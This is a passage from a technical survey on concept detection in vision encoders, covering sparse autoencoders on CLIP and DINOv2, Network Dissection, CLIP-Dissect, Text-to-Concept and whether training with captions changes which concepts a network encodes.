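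Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the dictionary that ordinary training tends to produce, and Dhimoïla and colleagues show that a dictionary with more sharing can reproduce similar embeddings with little loss of accuracy. How well a dictionary reproduces the embeddings therefore can't establish which one CLIP "really" uses. For someone who wants to detect stripes in photographs, whether a latent is active when people see stripes matters more than whether it is also active for the word "striped". Neither study measured whether latents match what people see.

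### Comparing latents with human labels

Klotz and colleagues made that comparison for SAEs trained on CLIP and on DINOv2. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on photographs from CUB and COCO. They counted a concept as detected whenever its latent's activation was above zero.

Since feature splitting can spread a concept over several latents, the team matches each label to a small set of latents. They first pick the latent that agrees best with the label, then set aside the photographs it covers and pick the latent that agrees best with the label on the rest. They repeat this until another latent would no longer raise F1. The concept counts as present if any latent in the set is active. Most experiments allow up to three latents per concept.

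Suppose we have ten photographs, and photographs 1 to 4 show a striped belly. One latent is active on photographs 1 and 2, and another on 3, 4 and 5. Their F1 scores for detecting the striped belly are 0.67 and 0.57, but together they are active on photographs 1 to 5, which gives an F1 score of 0.89.

The rule "any latent is active" works when each latent covers some of the cases, such as striped bellies on different kinds of birds. It fails in an example from Klotz and colleagues, where one latent responds to stripes and another to the belly, because it would also accept a bird with striped wings and a plain belly. Detecting a striped belly there requires both latents to be active at once, which the procedure can't express.

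Larger dictionaries have an advantage in this kind of search because more of their latents will match a label by accident. The researchers therefore ran the same search on an untrained SAE with random weights and subtracted its score. They also used the untrained SAE to check existing measures of interpretability. A widely used monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a latent, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on another measure, which compares how embeddings are grouped before and after the SAE. The match with human labels was clearly lower for the untrained SAE, as it should be.

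A match with labels could still come from the species or the background. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs so that ideally only one thing changed. Their bird set has 2,933 pairs of images, in which, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted. Their COCO set has 2,534 pairs, in which one kind of object disappears from the scene. The score for the bird pairs is

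$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the yes-or-no answer for the attribute that the edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the one it removes. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the latents for "spotted" switch on in 30 and off in 10, while those for "plain" switch off in 25 and on in 5. The score is then 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, out of a possible 2. For COCO, only the removal counts, so the maximum is 1. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both datasets.

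The table shows how the results for CLIP changed as the dictionary grew.

| | CUB, match with labels | CUB, response to edits | COCO, match with labels | COCO, response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Similar to match | Rises, then levels off | Falls at large sizes |
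| Matryoshka, with nested dictionaries | Peaks at 256 | Similar to match | Rises, then levels off | Rises up to 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises | Roughly stable | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

Klotz and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries match labels better but respond less reliably to real changes, and they recommend moderate sizes. Their results show this trade-off for TopK on CUB and for three of the four SAE types on COCO, but for BatchTopK and Matryoshka on CUB the two measures rise and fall together. The decline in responsiveness was also milder for DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on DINOv2's embeddings of birds responded best at the largest dictionary sizes.

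Overfitting may explain some of the decline on CUB, which has fewer than 12,000 photographs. As the dictionary grew, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs became worse at reproducing embeddings of new bird photographs. But on COCO, reproduction kept improving while the response to edits got worse, so overfitting is a less likely explanation there.

The edits are imperfect. When the team rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had accepted, they rejected about 11%. Editing one attribute, such as a bird's breast pattern, also changed the answers for attributes that should have stayed the same, in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. The team considers these rates low, but for birds that is about one in five answers. Unintended changes in the images may account for some of this.

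The latents matched to "orange upperparts" were also active for birds with orange underparts, so they detected the colour but not its position. Those matched to "purple underparts" failed on all four of their top images, probably because CUB contains very few such birds. For "striped breast", the latents were sometimes right where the human label was wrong.

To set an upper limit for the SAEs, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original embeddings. With CLIP, the probes matched the human labels much better than any SAE did, so the embeddings contain information about the attributes that the SAEs do not isolate in single latents or small sets of them. Designers can use an SAE to find concepts they hadn't thought to look for, but if they have labelled photographs of a concept, such as striped bellies, a probe will probably detect it more reliably.

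## How CLIP's concepts differ from those of image networks trained without captions

Probes and sparse autoencoders work on any image network, so researchers can use them to test whether training with captions changes which concepts a network encodes. The first large comparisons between networks used the simpler method of looking for concepts in single units.

### Concepts in single units

A unit of a convolutional network, also called a filter or neuron, produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether such units detect concepts that people can name. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each unit, the method

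1. finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed;
2. enlarges the grid to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold;
3. compares the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), calculated by summing the shared area and the combined area over the whole dataset, then dividing the first sum by the second. A unit counts as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. This standard is lenient because if a unit marks as many pixels as the concept covers, only 7.7% of those pixels need to overlap with the concept.

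Paid workers then judged the labels for units that people could interpret. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, compared with 91% of labels written by people. They accepted only 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer, partly because Broden has few labels for simple visual patterns.

Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can reverse it and make the same predictions. A linear probe could also recover every concept as well as before. The number of detectors therefore measures how well individual units match concepts, and a low count doesn't mean that the concepts are missing from the network.

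Bau and colleagues examined ten versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained without human labels, for example by colouring grey photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles made from images. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, while a version trained to classify scenes had the most detectors overall. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, as one might expect, since its input images were all grey.

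Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that the concepts were often spread over several units. For each concept, they learned a weight $w_k$ for every unit in a layer and predicted the concept's region from the weighted sum

$$M(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}\{A_k(x)>T_k\}\Big)$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the unit's activation at a given point and $T_k$ its threshold. The list of weights is a concept vector, and using a single unit amounts to setting all the other weights to zero. They also learned a second set of vectors that predict only whether the concept appears somewhere in the image.

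In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the weighted sum of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of concepts when marking where the concept appeared, and for 88% when predicting whether it was present. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or covered very small areas. For most kinds of concept, using more than about 50 of the layer's 256 units didn't improve predictions of presence. Individual units also helped represent several concepts. For example, one responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

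Combining units improved how well they marked regions by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without labels. The networks trained without labels evidently spread each concept across more units, so Network Dissection probably underestimated how much they encode about objects.

Fong and Vedaldi then compared the concept vectors with one another. Among vectors learned to mark a concept's region, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse", with cosines of 0.81 and 0.73. Among vectors learned to predict whether a concept is present, the nearest were "muzzle" and "paw", with 0.73 and 0.65. The network was the same, so the difference comes from the task used to learn the vectors. A muzzle is good evidence that a dog is somewhere in the picture, but it covers only a small part of the dog. The presence vectors were also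 arranged very differently in networks trained to track objects in video or to predict sounds than in the other networks. Comparing two networks by their neighbouring concepts is therefore fair only if both sets of vectors were learned for the same task.

### Using CLIP to name another network's units

Both of these methods need images with concept labels. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the labels with scores from CLIP. The method passes a set of unlabelled images through the network and records how strongly each unit responds to each image. CLIP then scores how well each image matches every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. The method names each unit after the word whose scores best match the unit's responses.

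Comparing the two lists by cosine works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. A better measure uses only the set $B_k$ of images that activate unit $k$ most:

$$\text{match}(t,k)=\log\prod_{x\in B_k}p(t\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$ after a softmax over the word list. The second term lowers the result for words that fit the top images of many units. Oikarinen and Weng recommend a version that also gives less weight to lower-ranked images.

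Suppose a unit responds to stripes on any object, and the second term is the same for "zebra" and "striped". CLIP gives a photograph of a zebra a probability of 0.6 for "zebra" and 0.2 for "striped". It gives a photograph of a striped shirt 0.01 for "zebra" and 0.5 for "striped".

| The unit's three top images | Product for "zebra" | Product for "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Three zebras | 0.216 | 0.008 |
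| Two zebras and a striped shirt | 0.0036 | 0.020 |

A unit that detects stripes gets the wrong name if all the images that activate it most show zebras, but a single striped shirt among them is enough to correct it. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect made such errors. It gave the name "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue, a mistake that human annotators also made. It completely missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds.

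When the word list contained ImageNet's 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95% of an ImageNet classifier's output units, compared with 16% using cosine similarity. But each output unit stands for a whole class, which is the kind of concept CLIP recognises best. Two evaluators judged that about 66% of the names for randomly chosen hidden units fit the ten images that activated each unit most. The names tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% or 5%, where activations were weaker, showed something only loosely related.

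Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with images from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, and CLIP-Dissect still named 22 of 59 bird units correctly. It identified a unit for the little blue heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. The unit and CLIP's score for "heron" must have ranked these pictures in a similar order. Agreement between two networks therefore doesn't prove that a concept is in the image.

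Researchers now also use CLIP-Dissect to name the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP's image encoder. The names covered 96% of Broden's concepts but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that SAEs often lack concepts that users want. However, CLIP-Dissect gives each latent only its best-matching name, so a word that always ranks second to a near-synonym counts as missing. Many common words also don't describe anything visible. And because the method names CLIP's latents using CLIP's own text scores, it can't expose an error that the latents and the scores share.

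### Units that respond to a thing and to its written name

Some units in CLIP are unlike any that Network Dissection found. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe a unit late in CLIP's image encoder that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and an image of the word "spider". These inputs look very different and share only their meaning. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compares such units with "concept cells" in the human brain, which respond to a particular person or thing however it is presented. It found that networks trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text, matched activity in the hippocampus better than image-only networks did.

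Such units are useful in CLIP's training because captions often repeat words printed in the image, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* points out, and reading the word is then an easy way to find the right caption. Reading is much less useful to an ImageNet classifier. Oikarinen and Weng did find a unit in an early layer of one that responds to text and labels, but detecting letters is much simpler than linking the word "spider" to the animal.

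The same ability makes CLIP easy to mislead. When Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) tested other variations, including hidden letters and visual puns, and found that CLIP's output usually matched the written word when it conflicted with the picture. Researchers are still working on defences, for example in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026).

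In concept detection, a page from a field guide could therefore score high for "striped belly" because those words are printed next to a plain-bellied bird. The score would reflect the text in the image rather than the concept the user is looking for.

### Querying a standard image network with text

A standard image network has no text encoder, but it can borrow CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, pass ImageNet's training images through both networks and fit a linear map from one set of embeddings to the other:

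$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big\|W^{\top}f(x)+b-g(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the standard network's embedding of image $x$, and $g(x)$ is CLIP's. This step uses no captions and no labels. Afterwards, the program maps a new image's embedding into CLIP's space and compares it with the text embedding $y$ of any phrase. Apart from the scaling to length one, the score is

$$y\cdot\big(W^{\top}f(x)+b\big)=(Wy)\cdot f(x)+y\cdot b$$

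The phrase thus becomes a concept vector $Wy$ in the standard network's own space, without any example photographs of the concept.

Moayeri and colleagues tested networks with about 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet. They used the text encoder of a CLIP model that has about 80 million parameters and was trained on roughly 300 times as many images.

| Test | Result for the standard networks |
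|---|---|
| Sorting ImageNet photographs into 17 broad categories, such as insects | 85% for vision transformers trained without labels |
| Naming colours | Most did better than CLIP |
| Naming textures and shapes | Far better than guessing |
| Reading digits | Most barely better than guessing |

CLIP also struggled with digits, but it did better than any of the standard networks, which is consistent with CLIP learning to read when they don't.

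The colour result is surprising because the map is fitted to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, yet it gives better answers than CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image encoder is less sensitive to colour than to other simple properties. The map may also help, since it can reproduce only what the other network's embedding predicts and so could drop some of the information that misleads CLIP about colour.

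Moayeri and colleagues also used an ImageNet classifier to score RIVAL10's photographs for the dataset's attributes. Measured against the human labels, the scores had an AUC of 0.8. A concept bottleneck model built on these scores reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a classifier that used the true attribute labels. But the photographs come from only ten classes, and the network had already learned ImageNet's categories, so it could have inferred many attributes from the class. The AUCs for CHILI aren't comparable because they were measured within single classes, where knowing the class doesn't help.

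The success of such a simple map shows that the two kinds of network arrange images in broadly similar ways. In many cases, the map explained more than 60% of the variation in the target embeddings, though that still leaves a lot unexplained. A good overall fit is also weak evidence that both networks encode the same details, because large differences, such as those between classes, dominate the measure. If belly patterns accounted for 0.5% of the variation, a map that lost them completely could still explain 99.5%.

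Maps in the opposite direction, from CLIP to the other networks, worked less well. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP's embeddings having fewer dimensions, which gives the linear map fewer inputs. Another possible reason is that CLIP discards visual details that the other networks keep. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### A text encoder for DINOv2

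More recently, in *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2025), Jose and colleagues kept DINOv2 frozen, added a few trainable layers on top, and trained a new text encoder on image-caption pairs to match the image embeddings. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that DINOv2's embeddings can be used to classify images by class name, and even to mark the region that matches a phrase, although DINOv2 was trained without text.

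Text-to-Concept can use only the part of DINOv2's embedding that predicts CLIP's. A new text encoder doesn't have that restriction, and because DINOv2 stays frozen, training on captions can't remove visual details from its embedding. But the text encoder still learns what phrases mean from captions. If captions rarely mention striped bellies, the vector for that phrase may be unreliable even if DINOv2's embedding records the stripes clearly.

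### Shared and unique concepts

All the comparisons so far start from a list of words, so they can't find a concept that nobody thought to include. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let a single SAE learn one set of latents for three networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. Each network has its own encoder and its own dictionary of directions, but the latents have the same numbering in all three. In each training step, the program

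1. picks one network at random, such as SigLIP;
2. uses that network's encoder to turn its activations into a short list of active latents, $Z$;
3. uses all three dictionaries to reconstruct each network's activations from this one list.

The loss adds up the three errors:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\|A^{(j)}-Z\,D^{(j)}\big\|$$

where $A^{(j)}$ stands for the activations of network $j$ and $D^{(j)}$ for its dictionary. If a latent stands for curves, it has to help reconstruct curves in all three networks, whichever of them supplied the list.

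Thasarathan and colleagues found shared latents for colours, simple shapes, parts, whole objects and groups of objects. The latents that the networks shared most also tended to matter most for reconstructing their activations. Some latents belonged mainly to one network. DINOv2's included cues for depth, perspective and geometry, while SigLIP had latents that combine images with written text, much like CLIP's multimodal neurons.

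The training method favours latents that the networks share. If only DINOv2 encodes depth, a depth latent lowers the loss when DINOv2 supplies the list of active latents, but SigLIP's encoder can't determine when to activate it. A latent for a shared concept lowers the loss whichever network supplies the list. The large number of shared latents is therefore partly a product of the method, and the latents specific to one network are more informative because they emerged despite it. A probe may still recover a concept from SigLIP even if the concept has no latent of its own there.

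*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that each network in such a system keeps a separate dictionary, so the networks share only the numbering of their latents. SPARC, a stricter method, requires the same latents to be active for every network but also keeps separate dictionaries.

### What DINOv2 encodes

Fel and colleagues studied DINOv2 alone in more detail. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on its tokens, allowing eight active latents per token. The SAE explained more than 88% of the variation. To make the dictionary more reproducible, they required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

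They then measured which latents matter for different tasks. Suppose a linear classifier with weights $W$ makes predictions from the tokens $A$. Since the SAE approximates $A$ as $ZD$, the predictions are approximately

$$A\,W^{\top}\approx Z\,(D\,W^{\top})$$

A latent's importance for a class is its average activation multiplied by its entry for that class in $DW^{\top}$, which measures how strongly the latent's direction affects the class.

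The three tasks they tested relied on largely different latents:

- **Classification** drew on the widest range. It included latents that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere in the image except on the object.
- **Segmentation**, or dividing an image into regions, relied on latents for the edges of objects.
- **Depth estimation** relied on three families of cues that people also use to judge depth with one eye.

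An "Elsewhere" latent would be easy to misname. If it is active on the grass around a rabbit, someone looking at a heatmap might think it detects grass, even though the classifier uses it as evidence for the rabbit.

DINOv2 also encodes where each patch lies in the image. In the later layers, this information occupies only about two dimensions, enough for a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Neighbouring patches still have similar representations after this information is removed. Other latents occur only on a few extra tokens that DINOv2 has alongside the patches. These latents represent properties of the whole scene, such as its lighting or whether the photograph is blurred by motion. Captions rarely mention any of this, so CLIP plausibly encodes it less clearly. But Fel and colleagues did not build a comparable dictionary for CLIP, so the main evidence for a difference is the DINOv2-specific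 latents that Thasarathan and colleagues found.

Fel and colleagues also question whether a concept is always a direction. A token adds up the weighted averages from several attention heads, so it could be a sum of several mixtures. One might place it near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours, and a third near "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a limited region around a typical example, whereas a concept score keeps rising as an embedding moves further along the direction, even past the most typical rabbit. This is still a hypothesis, but it would also apply to CLIP's vision transformers because it is based on how attention works.

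None of these studies of shared or unique latents measures how reliably either network detects human-labelled attributes. Klotz and colleagues compared the networks on this using separate SAEs. They found that larger dictionaries reduced the response to edited images less for DINOv2 than for CLIP.

### Captions or data?

Besides differing in their use of captions, DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier learn from different images, and from very different numbers of them. A concept that appears only in SigLIP might therefore come from its captions, its images or both. The older comparisons have the same weakness. Bau and colleagues found more detectors in networks trained on scenes than in networks trained on ImageNet, but the two groups differed in both photographs and labels.

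Researchers have to train both kinds of network on the same images to isolate the effect of captions. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), Santurkar and colleagues did this with CLIP and an image-only contrastive method, then measured how well the embeddings transferred to new classification tasks. Captions helped when the dataset was large and its captions were descriptive and consistent, and the image-only method then couldn't match CLIP even with additional images. Adding less suitable captions could make the embeddings worse.

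Consistent captions matter because the loss pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption. If one person captions a photograph "a sparrow on a branch" and another captions a similar one "my garden this morning", training pulls the two image embeddings towards different texts. An image-only method avoids this problem because it compares images only with altered versions of themselves.

In a larger comparison, *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and image-only models on the same web images and connected each image encoder to a language model that answers questions about pictures. The image-only models improved more as the researchers added parameters and data, and eventually performed about as well as CLIP on a wide range of questions. Training on images that contain a lot of text also made the image-only models better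 at questions about charts and documents, so even the ability to encode writing doesn't depend on captions.

These results make it unlikely that image-only training generally misses the concepts people ask about. But question answering is an easier test of an encoder than text scoring, because the language model learns to use the embeddings and can combine information from many patches, while a text score measures the concept with one fixed vector. CLIP's captions may therefore matter less for getting a concept into the image embedding than for aligning it with the text embedding of a phrase that describes it.

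Schrodi and colleagues changed the captions while keeping the images fixed, and attributed CLIP's bias towards objects to captions that leave out most attributes. Together with Santurkar and colleagues' results, this suggests that the content of the captions matters as much as whether a network is trained with them. A CLIP-like model trained on captions that describe each bird's belly could therefore encode the belly's pattern better than DINOv2 does.
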